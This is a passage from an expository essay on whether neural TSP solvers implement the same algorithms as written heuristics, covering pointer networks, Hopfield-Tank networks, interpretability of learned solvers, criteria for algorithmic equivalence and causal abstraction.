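This time the sum runs over all cities, so it summarises the map and the tour so far, while μ_v describes the candidate. The square brackets join the two results into one vector, and θ₅ reduces that to a single number. The loop selects the unvisited city with the highest Q, changes its tag to 1, and runs the network again. The network uses the same seven sets of weights for every city, so one trained on small maps also runs on larger ones.

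The program has to keep its own list of visited cities, and the tags only pass a copy of that list to the network. Unlike the loop above, the program inserts the chosen city wherever it lengthens the tour least instead of appending it, because Dai and colleagues found that this works better.

Insertion, a written rule, can produce a shorter tour from a poor order of cities. On the line, the nearest-neighbour order 0, 1, −1.5, 4 gave a tour of length 13. If the program inserts the cities in that same order, it puts 4 next to 1 and gets a tour of length 11. Some of the quality of a learned solver's tours may therefore come from the code around the network.

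They set the weights with Q-learning, which trains the network to estimate future reward. The reward for adding a city was the change in the tour's value, which is minus the length that the city adds. For tours, they counted each later reward at a tenth of the one before. To their surprise, training with insertion worked better when they reversed the sign of the reward. They attribute this to the reversal shifting the focus to future rewards.

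Training with the reversed sign should lead a network to give high scores to cities that lengthen the tour a lot. This would make it similar to farthest insertion, a classical rule that adds distant cities first and so fixes the outline of the tour early. But this is a guess from the training set-up, and only a study of the trained network could confirm it. Dai and colleagues examined what their networks had learned for two other graph problems. One was to choose as few nodes as possible so that every link has a chosen node on at least one end. For that problem, the network seemed to balance a node's number of links against keeping the rest of the graph connected.

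A network trained on maps of 50 to 100 cities produced tours about 7% longer than the best known on random maps of that size, and about 12% longer on maps of 1,000 to 1,200 cities. On random maps, farthest insertion and a repair method called 2-opt did as well as the network and sometimes slightly better.

On 38 maps from TSPLIB, a public collection, the network's tours were on average 5% longer than the shortest possible tour, compared with 8% for farthest insertion and 24% for the nearest-neighbour rule. But Dai and colleagues trained a new network on each map and kept the best tour found during training. The 5% therefore came from a long search on each map, whereas the nearest-neighbour rule got a single pass.

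### A score that points at a city

The other learned heuristic that Hamrick and Mohamed cite comes from Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*. They used two recurrent networks. The first reads the coordinates of the cities one after another and stores a vector e_j for each city j. The second produces the tour, and d_i is its vector at step i. The score of city j at that step is

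u_j = vᵀ tanh(W₁e_j + W₂d_i),

where training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector v, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_j = exp(u_j) / Σ_k exp(u_k).

If only two cities remained, with scores of −2.4 and −2.5, their probabilities would be about 0.52 and 0.48.

Earlier networks had used scores of this kind, known as attention, to set how much each input contributed to the next calculation. A pointer network uses the scores as its output, to select one of the inputs. The number of possible answers grows with the number of cities, so one network can handle maps of different sizes.

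Vinyals and colleagues trained the network by imitation, on a million maps paired with tours. For up to 20 cities the tours were optimal. For 50 cities they came from approximate algorithms, and the network's tours were slightly shorter than those of the weakest algorithm it imitated, with an average length of 6.42 against 6.46. The network therefore had not simply reproduced the algorithm behind its training data, although the search that followed may account for some of the improvement.

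That search was a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial tours at each step instead of one. Vinyals and colleagues restricted it to valid tours because the network sometimes repeated a city or left one out. Without this restriction, the search would have found no valid tour for at least 10% of the maps with more than 20 cities. Training on a million correct examples had taught the network to visit every city once most of the time, whereas a mask that excludes cities already visited guarantees it.

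How well the learned score worked also depended on the size of the map. A network trained on 5 to 20 cities came within about 1.5% of the best approximate algorithm at 25 cities. At 50 cities its tours averaged 7.66, about 32% longer than that algorithm's 5.79, and even the weakest algorithm did better. The nearest-neighbour rule is as simple to state and apply for 50 cities as for 20, but whatever rule the network had learned did not carry over in the same way.

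In both solvers, ordinary code handles the cities as discrete tokens. It keeps the list of visited cities, applies the mask, advances the loop and returns the finished tour. The networks turn a description of the map into numbers, and one comparison of those numbers at each step connects the networks to the code.

### Later solvers and learned repairs

Later solvers replaced the recurrent networks with transformers and trained them by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the tour length as the reward, so they no longer needed examples of good tours. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers* (Narad, Boussioux and Wagner, 2025) reports that one influential model of this kind produces tours 1.4% longer than the optimum on random maps of 50 cities, or 0.07% longer with additional techniques. The paper's own solver, for 100 cities, finds tours within about 1% of the optimum.

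Maps from outside the training distribution are harder. *Pointerformer* (2023) describes another transformer solver, one version of which finds tours within 1% of the optimum on five TSPLIB maps of 51 to 76 cities, taking about a fifth of a second for each. An earlier learned solver in the same comparison produced a tour 50% longer than the optimum on one of these maps, berlin52. Dai and colleagues report that the nearest-neighbour tour for that map is only 19% longer than the optimum.

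Learned solvers are still compared against classical programs. Narad and colleagues describe Concorde, an exact solver, as the gold standard for proving that a tour is optimal, which it can do for maps with tens of thousands of cities. They count LKH, a heuristic program, among the most effective solvers for large maps in practice. They also say that a central challenge for learned solvers is to generalise to map sizes beyond those in the training data. The main attraction of learned solvers is speed, since a trained network can build a good tour in milliseconds.

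LKH belongs to a different branch of heuristic search, which starts from a complete tour and improves it. The simplest such method, 2-opt, removes two links from the tour, reverses the stretch between them, and reconnects the ends. If the new tour is shorter, the program keeps it and tries again.

On the line, one such move turns the nearest-neighbour tour into the shortest one. The program removes the links from 1 to −1.5 and from 4 to 0, which have a total length of 6.5. It then connects 1 to 4 and −1.5 to 0, which adds 4.5, so the tour shortens from 13 to 11.

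A network can also guide this search. The review by Narad and colleagues covers solvers in which a learned policy chooses the 2-opt moves, and a system called NeuroLKH, in which a network scores the links between cities and LKH uses those scores in its search. As in the tour-building loop, the network guides the choices and the written code keeps the tour valid. A 2-opt move always turns one valid tour into another, so even a badly trained network cannot make the program skip a city.

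The review also covers solvers that predict all parts of a tour in parallel, including some that use diffusion, which starts from noise and refines it in stages. These solvers do not add one city at a time, so they are not learned versions of the tour-building loop, although some programs pass their predictions to a classical search.

A neural network can also write a symbolic heuristic. A programmer can ask a language model to write h in Python, run the code on a set of test maps, then send back the tour lengths and ask for a better heuristic. The rule about turning round could have been written this way. The route planner would contain no neural network, and anyone could read its heuristic, though nobody might know how the language model arrived at it.

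### A network without the loop

Hopfield and Tank (1985), in *"Neural" Computation of Decisions in Optimization Problems*, used a method in which h has no role. For n cities, their network has an n × n grid of units. The activation V_Xi lies between 0 and 1 and indicates how strongly city X occupies position i on the tour. In a finished tour, each row and each column has exactly one active unit.

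The code is local, and Hopfield and Tank calculated the weights from the distances instead of training them.

They chose the weights so that the network would reduce a quantity called its energy:

```
E =  A/2 × Σ_X Σ_i Σ_(j≠i)  V_Xi V_Xj
   + B/2 × Σ_i Σ_X Σ_(Y≠X)  V_Xi V_Yi
   + C/2 × (Σ_X Σ_i V_Xi − n)²
   + D/2 × Σ_X Σ_(Y≠X) Σ_i  d_XY V_Xi (V_Y,i+1 + V_Y,i−1)
```

The first term penalises a city that occupies two positions, and the second penalises two cities in the same position. The third is zero only if the activations add up to n. The fourth includes the distance d_XY between cities X and Y whenever they are next to each other on the tour. The position after the last is the first, so this term also includes the return to the starting city.

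The network lowers E by continuous change. If u_Xi is the input to a unit, then

du_Xi/dt = −u_Xi/τ − ∂E/∂V_Xi and V_Xi = ½(1 + tanh(u_Xi/u₀)),

where τ sets the time scale and u₀ determines how sharply a unit switches between off and on. The input falls if a higher activation would raise the energy, and rises if it would lower it. All the units change at once until the grid settles. The descent has to begin with slightly uneven values, because each route appears in the grid as 2n equivalent tours, with n possible starting points and two directions. From a perfectly even start, the network could never settle on one of them.

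In 20 runs on a map of ten cities, the network reached a valid tour 16 times. About half of the runs ended in one of the two shortest of the 181,440 possible tours. For 30 cities the network needed 900 units, and Hopfield and Tank describe their results at that size as fragmentary. The best tour it found had length 5.07, while a classical heuristic had found one of length 4.26.

Whether the Hopfield and Tank network is another implementation of heuristic search or a different algorithm depends partly on what happens in the middle of a run. After the tour-building loop has chosen five cities, the program holds a list of them. Halfway through the network's run, the grid might show three cities that each partly occupy positions 9, 10 and 1. Hopfield and Tank point out that no tour is defined at that stage, though they suggest thinking of it as many similar tours under consideration at once.

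They also tested whether the intermediate values matter by allowing the units to be only fully on or fully off. The resulting tours were little better than random, so the method needs the states that match no partial tour.

| Solver | What picks the next city | What prevents repeat visits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour planner | a written distance rule | a list in the program |
| Graph-embedding solver | a trained network | a list in the program |
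| Pointer network | a trained network with beam search | a mask in the program |
| Hopfield and Tank network | nothing, since all positions change together | penalties in the energy |

By Marr's standard, which includes both the steps and the representations, the last solver uses a different algorithm from the first three. A looser description could group it with 2-opt, since both keep lowering a number until no small change lowers it further. Whether that description is too loose for the two to count as "the same algorithm" depends on the criteria for sameness.

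The last column of the table also shows why the method was fragile. On a valid tour the three penalties are zero and the energy is D times the length, so the two tours on the line have energies of 13D and 11D. Suppose the network switches off the unit for the city at 4 in the shorter tour. The third term rises to C/2, but the fourth falls from 11D to 2.5D because both links to that city disappear. If C is less than 17 times D, the grid with the missing city has lower energy than the best tour. This factor of 17 changes with the map and the unit of distance. If D is too large, the network drops cities, and if D is too small, distances hardly affect the result.

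Wilson and Pawley (1988), in *On the stability of the Travelling Salesman Problem algorithm*, tried to scale the method up to maps of practical size and to improve the algorithm, but found no satisfactory way to do either. Potvin and Smith, in *Artificial Neural Networks for Combinatorial Optimization*, say that this work raised serious doubts about the approach and seems to have dampened enthusiasm for the field.

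Kahng's *Traveling Salesman Heuristics and Embedding Dimension in the Hopfield Model* reports that even the ten-city results had become known for being hard to reproduce. When Kahng ran the network with the published settings on random ten-city maps, about 85% of the runs ended without a valid tour. *Simulation tests of the optimization method of Hopfield and Tank* suggests that the difficulty may come from a reporting error in the 1985 article, which misstated a key parameter by four orders of magnitude.

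A misprint could explain the failed replications, but not obviously the trouble with larger maps. Kahng cites experiments, which his own confirmed, in which D had to shrink towards zero relative to C as maps grew to keep every tour valid. With D at zero, the network ignores distance and returns random tours.

In one of his remedies, Kahng adjusted the weights so that nearby cities were more likely to become neighbours on the tour, which gave valid tours on almost 92% of maps. This is much the same preference as the nearest-neighbour rule, but it exists only as changes to many weights, not as a function that the program calls.

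Later versions dealt with invalid tours more thoroughly, mostly by changing how the energy represents the constraints, but tour quality remained a weakness. *Limitations of neural networks for solving traveling salesman problems* finds that such networks suit maps with geometric distances but not tables of random distances, where they can fail on as few as ten cities. Potvin and Smith report tours about as good as those from the nearest-neighbour heuristic for up to 100 cities. At the time, a good classical heuristic routinely came within 1% of the optimum for thousands of cities.

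### Looking inside a learned heuristic

The Hopfield and Tank network is at least easy to interpret, because its designers assigned a meaning to every unit. Nobody assigns meanings to the units of a trained solver, so Narad and colleagues tried to find out what theirs represents. Their solver is a transformer with an encoder that turns a map of 100 cities into one vector per city, and a decoder that uses these vectors to score the candidates for the next city at each step. They studied the encoder's final vectors, before the decoder has chosen any cities.

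Because the directions for different items can overlap, a single unit in such a vector may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating them. It is a second, smaller-scale network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the first, and it works in three steps:

1. It multiplies an activation vector x by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector: z = W_enc x + b. The result z has more entries than x, four times as many in this case.
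2. It keeps the largest entries of z, here a tenth of them, and sets the rest to zero, which gives a sparse vector s.
3. It tries to rebuild the original from what is left: x̂ = W_decᵀ s + b_dec.

Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ as close as possible to x. Each entry of s corresponds to a fixed direction in activation space, so the autoencoder describes every activation vector as a sum of relatively few directions from a large set. Researchers call these entries features, and hope that an autoencoder forced to use few of them at a time will find ones that each stand for a single thing.

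Narad and colleagues collected activation vectors from 100,000 random maps and tried several settings for the autoencoder. They chose one based on how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the vectors and how interpretable its features looked. To see what a feature responded to, they drew the cities of ten maps in one picture and coloured each city by the feature's activation.

Three kinds of feature recurred. Boundary features were active for cities on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form if stretched around all the cities. Cluster features were active for cities in dense regions. Separator features divided the map along a straight or curved line.

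All of these could help a solver. The shortest tour in the plane never crosses itself, so it visits the cities on the hull in their order around it. On the line, the hull consists of the two end cities, −1.5 and 4, and a score that accounted for them could avoid the tour of length 13. But Narad and colleagues describe their evidence as "primarily correlational". The pictures show where a feature is active and do not establish that the decoder uses it.

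The boundary features also have a simpler possible explanation, which is that they respond only to large or small coordinates. All the maps came from random points in the same square, so cities on the hull mostly lie near the square's edges, and a feature of this kind would be active for many of the same cities. Testing the features on maps whose cities all lie near the middle of the square could distinguish the two explanations, because the hull would then be far from the edges. Narad and colleagues include only a few illustrations from other kinds of map. They also warn that the features may partly reflect the distribution of the training data or the design of the autoencoder.

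They propose two further tests. One would be to switch a feature off, or strengthen it, and check whether the probability of the next city and the length of the tour change as predicted. The other would be to check whether a feature helps predict the next city once the coordinates are taken into account.

Positive results would still leave most of the rule unknown. A network might use information about which cities lie on the boundary to visit them in order, to postpone them, or to estimate the length of the remaining trip. Each of these uses would be a different heuristic.

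### Consequences for steps 2 to 4

Both solvers that Hamrick and Mohamed cite replace the written heuristic with a network, so step 3 of the argument is sound. Step 4, that one algorithmic account has both symbolic and neural realisations, needs more careful wording because the solvers do not share exactly the same search. One inserts cities, while the other appends them and follows several partial tours at once. The step holds in its strict form when a programmer changes only h, which any of these solvers would allow. It does not extend to every neural solver, since the Hopfield and Tank network has no such search loop.

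Step 2 treats how the heuristic is realised as a matter of implementation. This holds for the search, but a reader cannot tell from the search code what the score measures. In the two-unit network, changing one weight replaced the nearest-neighbour rule with a preference for driving to the right, while the loop, the mask and the network's design stayed the same.

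## What makes two procedures the same algorithm

Step 4 of the travelling salesman argument is that one algorithm has both symbolic and neural realisations. This is hard to judge without a criterion for when two programs run the same algorithm. Several criteria exist, and they give different results for the route planner.

### Four criteria applied to the tour-building loop

Under the most permissive criterion, two procedures are the same algorithm if they return the same results for the same inputs. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Algorithms, equivalence of* defines equivalence this way, though its definition also allows the history of the computation to be compared. If only results count, checking every tour in the traveling salesman problem is the same algorithm as the 1962 method that Cook reports, because both return the shortest tour. But for 33 cities there are about 10³⁵ tours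 to check, while the running time of the 1962 method grows as n²2ⁿ, which is about 10¹³ for 33 cities. Most people would want to call these different algorithms.

A stricter criterion requires the same sequence of steps. *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) discusses a precise version called behavioural equivalence, which requires two procedures to have the same possible states, the same starting states and the same rule for getting from one state to the next. Whether the network and written-rule versions of the planner meet this criterion depends on what counts as a step. The two-unit network from the four-city example gives every city exactly the nearest-neighbour score, so the two planners pass through identical states if each call to h is one step. If each arithmetic operation is a step, they differ within the first call, where the network computes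 two activations and the written rule looks up one distance.

Another criterion compares intermediate variables and ignores the order of operations. Both planners keep a partial tour, a list of unvisited cities and a score for each candidate. The written rule also uses a distance, which no single unit of the network equals, though the sum of two of its activations does. Whether the planners use the same algorithm therefore depends on whether a sum over units counts as a variable. Most tests of trained networks use a criterion of this kind, known as causal abstraction.

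The table compares the nearest-neighbour rule with this network before and after the training step that changed one output weight from −1 to −0.8.

| Criterion | Original network | Network after the training step |
|---|---|---|
| Same inputs and outputs | same | different |
| Same steps, one per call to h | same | different |
| Same steps, one per arithmetic operation | different | different |
| Same variables in the loop | same | same |
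| Same variables inside h | same, if a sum over units counts | the sum is still the distance, but it no longer fixes the score |

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a fourth criterion, which compares descriptions instead of programs. They call a description of a network's algorithm an interpretation, and count two interpretations as equivalent if everything that implements one also implements the other. "Append the nearest city" and "append the city with the best score" are not equivalent by this criterion. Every planner that implements the first also implements the second, but the network with the changed weight implements only the second. Under the first description, step 4 therefore holds only for networks that reproduce the nearest-neighbour choice.

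### Why no single criterion will do

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise relation that would group together all programs expressing the same algorithm. In response, Blass and his co-authors argued that no suitable relation exists, using Euclid's algorithm as their main example.

Mathematicians use the name "Euclidean algorithm" for two different procedures that find the largest number that divides two others. In most textbooks, one divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and repeats with the smaller number and the remainder. For 48 and 18 the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger, which takes the pair (48, 18) to (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6) and finally (6, 6). The subtraction version is slower, but a child who cannot yet divide can follow it.

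A third version measures the distance to the nearest multiple, above or below. The multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, which is 6 away. Since 6 divides 18, this version finishes without producing the 12. It is also called Euclid's algorithm, although it takes different steps and does not produce all the same intermediate values.

Translating two procedures into one basic programming language and comparing the results doesn't settle whether they are the same algorithm, because the answer can depend on the language chosen. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, for example, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so a procedure that divides and one that subtracts repeatedly can turn into the same program.

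Blass and colleagues think that much of the disagreement arises because people have different purposes. In their example, a program feeds the output of one calculation into another. It can store the whole intermediate result, which is faster, or recompute each piece when needed, which saves memory. A route planner can likewise store a table of distances or recompute them from coordinates. For 33 cities the table has 528 entries, and hardly anyone would care which method the planner used. For the 85,900 cities of the record instance, the table would have about 3.7 billion entries, and a programmer with a small device might well call the two planners different algorithms.

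People with other purposes distinguish algorithms differently. A mathematician who relies on the proven limit on the length of nearest-neighbour tours has to treat a version with a slightly different score as a new algorithm, because the proof doesn't cover it. A programmer who maintains the loop can treat all versions of h alike. Gurevich and Huggins (1998) made the general point in the title of their paper, *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

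Even when one person judges sameness for one purpose, Blass and colleagues doubt that if A is the same algorithm as B, and B the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Their example is the way Blass sorts exam papers. He splits the pile into small stacks, sorts each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and merges the stacks in pairs. With one paper per stack this is mergesort, and with all the papers in one stack it is insertion sort, which computer scientists regard as a different algorithm. The stack size can be increased gradually from one extreme to the other, and no single increase seems to change the algorithm.

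Training a network produces chains of this kind. Suppose the weight in the two-unit network moves from −1 to −0.8 in two hundred steps of 0.001. No single step seems to replace the nearest-neighbour rule with another, but the final network follows a different rule. On the four-city map, the tour changes when the weight passes −0.833, because the trip of length 3 to the right then counts as shorter than the trip of length 2.5 to the left. On another map, the tour changes at a different weight.

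These examples show that no neutral fact about whether two planners share an algorithm can settle step 4. Anyone who claims that they do has to specify the level of detail and the purpose of the comparison. The examples do not show that the phrase "the same algorithm" is meaningless, and Blass and colleagues accept that people use it and understand one another.

### The 1985 exchange between Broadbent and Rumelhart and McClelland

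Psychologists debated the same issue in 1985. McClelland and Rumelhart had proposed a model in which memories are distributed over many units. Donald Broadbent conceded that memory is probably distributed, but argued that this concerned only its physiological implementation. He placed psychological theory at Marr's computational level, so he thought psychological evidence could not count for or against a distributed model.

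In *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) replied that Broadbent had left out a level. Their model specified how a system represents information and the procedures it uses to store and retrieve that information, which is what Marr meant by the algorithmic level. Most psychological theories belong at that level too, including John Morton's logogen model, in which a separate detector, the logogen, collects evidence for each word. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore saw their model as a competitor to Morton's, not as an account of how neurons might implement it.

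Rumelhart and McClelland rejected two arguments for treating the distributed model as mere implementation. Broadbent had pointed out that a system with localised storage can compute anything a distributed system can. They answered that sorting algorithms can be equivalent in this sense while their running times grow at very different rates as lists get longer. Such differences matter to psychologists, who study which problems people find slow or hard and how performance declines under noise. They also argued that fitting the same data does not make one model an implementation of another, because two models can start from different assumptions about representation and still make nearly the same predictions in the cases that researchers have tested.

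Colleagues of Rumelhart and McClelland compared the logogen model to a program in Pascal, a high-level language, and the distributed model to the machine-oriented assembly code that a compiler produces from it. If the two are equivalent, they objected, it seems pointless to write psychology in assembly code. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that the match is exact only because a compiler produced the assembly code from the Pascal program. A programmer who starts in assembly code can write many programs that no Pascal program would compile into. Since no compiler links the levels of description in psychology, a high-level account may fit the underlying process only approximately.

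They preferred a comparison with physics. Newtonian mechanics is simpler than quantum field theory and makes the same predictions over a wide range, but fails outside it. On this view, logogens are convenient approximations to patterns in a distributed system. The logogen model requires deciding whether a word has one logogen or three, while a distributed model allows the equivalent of half a logogen.

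This reply gives another reason to doubt step 2 of the travelling salesman argument, which treats how the heuristic is realised as a matter of implementation. The written rule and a trained scoring network use different representations, and they also succeed and fail on different maps. The pointer network, for instance, did badly on maps much larger than those it had trained on. By Rumelhart and McClelland's standard, these are differences between algorithms, so the two heuristics are competing algorithms.

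As in the compiler comparison, the original two-unit network counts as an implementation of the nearest-neighbour rule because its weights are derived from the rule. A trained solver's weights are not derived from a rule, so the claim that it implements one is a hypothesis.

A defender of step 2 can still describe the algorithm more coarsely. Rumelhart and McClelland themselves concluded that there may be many sublevels within the algorithmic level, and that coarse descriptions can be useful. The description "score the unvisited cities and append the best" leaves everything inside h to implementation, but it is enough to work out that the planner visits every city once and calls h 528 times for a tour of 33 cities.

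But the same description fits a planner whose h returns random numbers, so it cannot explain why one planner finds shorter tours than another, which is the main question about a heuristic.

### Comparing networks without naming their algorithms

Sun and Toneva turned their criterion into a measurement, which they call congruity. It estimates whether two networks share an interpretation even if nobody knows what that interpretation is, and it works as follows:

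1. Make variants of each network that should preserve its interpretation.
2. Run the networks and their variants on the same inputs and collect the activation vectors.
3. Measure the distance between two networks by how badly the best linear map, of limited size, turns one set of activations into the other, in whichever direction is worse.
4. Find p₁, the share of trials in which the first network is at least as close to a variant of its own as to the second network, and p₂, the same share for the second network.
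5. Compute congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If both networks come from the same pool of implementations, each should be about as close to the other as to its own variants. Both shares are then about one half, and congruity is about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variants than to the other network, both shares are 1 and congruity is 0. Shares of 0.9 and 0.8 would give a congruity of 0.3.

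To check the measure, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six procedures by hand for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four begin by sorting the list. One of these then checks whether the sorted numbers alternate between odd and even, which works because a repeated number would put two equal numbers side by side. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and looks for repeats. With three numbers, [3, 1, 2] becomes [2, 0, 1], which has no repeats, while [1, 2, 2] becomes [0, 1, 1], which repeats 1.

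Sun and Toneva wrote the procedures in RASP, a language whose programs compile into transformers. For each procedure, they trained 100 networks of varying size, with two to six layers, under a constraint that kept the underlying procedure the same. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting procedures, but only 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

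The measure thus detected a family resemblance that comparing inputs and outputs would miss, since all six procedures solve the same task. It also gives a graded answer, which suits the chains that Blass and colleagues describe. However, Sun and Toneva do not state whether the 0.43 average includes comparisons of each procedure with itself. If it does, and those comparisons score close to 1, different sorting procedures average only about 0.24.

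The formula has a weakness too, because congruity can be high even when two algorithms have no implementations in common. Suppose the implementations of one algorithm all have nearly the same activations, while those of another are scattered around them. Networks in the compact group are always closest to their own variants, so p₁ is 1. Networks in the scattered group are closer to the compact group than to one another, so p₂ is 0 and congruity is 1. A high value is therefore more reliable evidence when p₁ and p₂ are both near one half.

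In one test, real language models had to supply the right name to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Earlier studies had found one mechanism for this in GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, against 0.73 and 0.92 within them. But the variants of each model came from altering attention heads that the task does not need, so they stayed close to the original and are a small sample of the systems that could implement the same algorithm. The families also differ in design and training data, which may account for part of the gap.

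Even in theory, the criterion depends on the choice of a level of description. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, two networks with the same outputs always share an interpretation, because one can choose the description that treats the whole network as a single box. In practice, choosing which alterations "preserve the interpretation" fixes the level. For the route planner, allowing any replacement of h means comparing search loops, while allowing only changes that keep every score the same means comparing scoring rules.

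### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Networks trained on modular addition can learn algorithms that look different in detail but similar when described more abstractly. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by n. On a clock face, where n = 12, 7 + 8 gives 3.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small transformers that had learned this task. According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they found that the networks placed each number on a circle and added angles, a method now called the clock. On a circle with twelve positions, 7 is at 210° and 8 at 240°. The sum is 450°, or 90° after a full turn, which is the position of 3. The network has only the cosine and sine of each angle, so it has to multiply them:

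cos(210° + 240°) = cos 210° cos 240° − sin 210° sin 240° = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

sin(210° + 240°) = sin 210° cos 240° + cos 210° sin 240° = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90°. A real network uses several such circles, each with a different spacing, called its frequency. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight.

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that other training settings led to a different method, the pizza, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 7 and 8, the average of (−0.87, −0.50) and (−0.50, −0.87) is (−0.68, −0.68), at 225°. Doubling this angle gives 450° again, which is 3. For 11 and 4, which also add to 3, the average is (0.18, 0.18), at 45°. Doubling this gives 90°, which is also 3, but this average is on the opposite side of the circle from the first and much closer to the centre, so the later layers have to treat the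 two averages alike. The average of opposite points, such as 1 and 7, is (0, 0), which contains no information about the sum, so the network would have to rely on circles with other spacings.

The clock and pizza methods produce the same outputs from the same inputs but differ in their intermediate variables. The clock's multiplication gives 7 + 8 and 11 + 4 the same vector, while the pizza's averaging gives them different vectors because the average also depends on the difference between the two numbers being added. Zhong and colleagues found both methods in a single network, which seemed to be evidence against the hope that networks trained on the same task converge on one solution.

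McCracken and colleagues argue that both methods are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they relate to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem allows one to do a sum through smaller remainders. Since 12 = 3 × 4 and the factors share no divisor, one can find 7 + 8 by working with remainders after division by 3 and by 4:

- by 3: the remainders are 1 and 2, their sum leaves 0, and the candidates are 0, 3, 6 and 9;
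- by 4: the remainders are 3 and 0, their sum leaves 3, and the candidates are 3, 7 and 11.

Only 3 is on both lists.

A network can do something similar with waves. Let each candidate answer k receive the score

h(k) = Σ cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n),

where the sum runs over the frequencies f that the network uses. With a = 7, b = 8 and n = 12, the wave with f = 4 peaks at 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the wave with f = 3 peaks at 3, 7 and 11. These are the two lists above. Added together, the waves give 3 a score of 2, and no other number scores more than 1.

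The frequencies need not divide n. The wave with f = 5 peaks only at 3, but is nearly as high at 8 and 10. The numbers where a wave is near its peak are separated by a step that depends on the frequency, and McCracken and colleagues call a set of them an approximate coset. Adding the waves with f = 1 and f = 5 again gives 3 a score of 2 and every other number at most 1. The network combines several approximate lists instead of exact ones, and these overlap strongly only at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, and prove that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of n is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones.

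They tested this on transformers of both kinds and on plain layered networks, with one to four layers. In the first layer, the input to nearly every unit was close to a sum of one wave in a and one in b, with the same frequency. Replacing the units with fitted waves preserved accuracy across a wide range of training settings, though the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. For n = 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that share a factor with n, as expected if they approximate the exact theorem. Plain networks with a single hidden layer and one-hot inputs did not follow the logarithmic pattern and learned about n/2 frequencies.

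The evidence that the networks use waves is strong. The claim that they share a single algorithm depends more on definitions than on evidence, because approximate cosets are defined so broadly that any wave-shaped unit is active on one. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge this in their proof, which they call simple for that reason.

They also describe what the networks share as "a consistent computational-level (in the sense of Marr's levels) solution". By Marr's definition, it is more specific than that. At the computational level, any two networks that add correctly modulo n are alike, including one that has memorised all n² answers. The approximate remainder theorem specifies waves, several frequencies and a vote among candidates, which excludes the memorising network. The theorem therefore fits better at a coarse sublevel of the algorithmic level, along with "score the cities and append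 the best".

McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures. That level of detail is enough for some questions about a network. But working out which sums leave the network with a weak signal requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza, because only the pizza's average shrinks when the two numbers are far apart on the circle.

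## What it takes for a network to implement an algorithm

Claiming that a trained network implements an algorithm requires a definition of "implements" and a way to test whether the network meets it. Philosophers have worked on the definition since the 1960s, mostly for minds and brains, and neural network researchers have recently developed tests.

### From matching states to matching causes

Under an early definition, a physical system implements an algorithm if its states map onto the algorithm's states in the right order. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces a version of this definition to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1967. The definition is too permissive because such mappings are very easy to find.

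On the map of four cities on a line, the nearest-neighbour planner passes through four partial tours, of one, two, three and four cities. We can match one o'clock on a clock to the first partial tour, two o'clock to the second, and so on. The clock then passes through states that match the planner's in the right order, so by this definition it is planning a tour. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 made the general point in what philosophers call triviality arguments.

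The clock does not implement the planner, because moving a city can change the planner's route but not the clock's movement. If the city at −1.5 had been at −3, the planner would have gone from 1 to 4 instead of turning back, but the clock would still have reached three o'clock. The clock also has no separate parts for the list of unvisited cities and the scores, both of which affect the planner's next choice.

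The philosopher David Chalmers therefore described computations as combinatorial state automata, machines whose state is a list of components. To implement one, a system must have a part for each component, and the causal relations among the parts must have the same structure as the automaton's rules for moving from one state to the next. Geiger, Harding and Icard share Chalmers's aim and use the theory of causal abstraction to define "the same structure" precisely.

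### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that calculates the variable's value from the values of other variables, called its parents. To run the model, one sets the input variables and then calculates each remaining variable once its parents have values. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations, and an ordinary program can also be written as one.

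Geiger, Harding and Icard use a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs agree, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, whereas pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can. Some researchers have argued that it takes a symbolic architecture. An obvious algorithm has four inputs and three steps:

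```
B1 = same(A1, A2)
B2 = same(A3, A4)
C  = same(B1, B2)
```

Here same returns 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 if they are not.

An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism, in the simplest case by holding the variable at a fixed value. Holding B2 at 1 cuts its connection to A3 and A4, so the answer C depends only on the first pair. An interchange intervention holds a variable at the value it takes on another input. The input the model is processing is the base, and the input that supplies the value is the source.

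Now let L be a detailed system, such as a network, and H a simpler algorithm. H is a causal abstraction of L if

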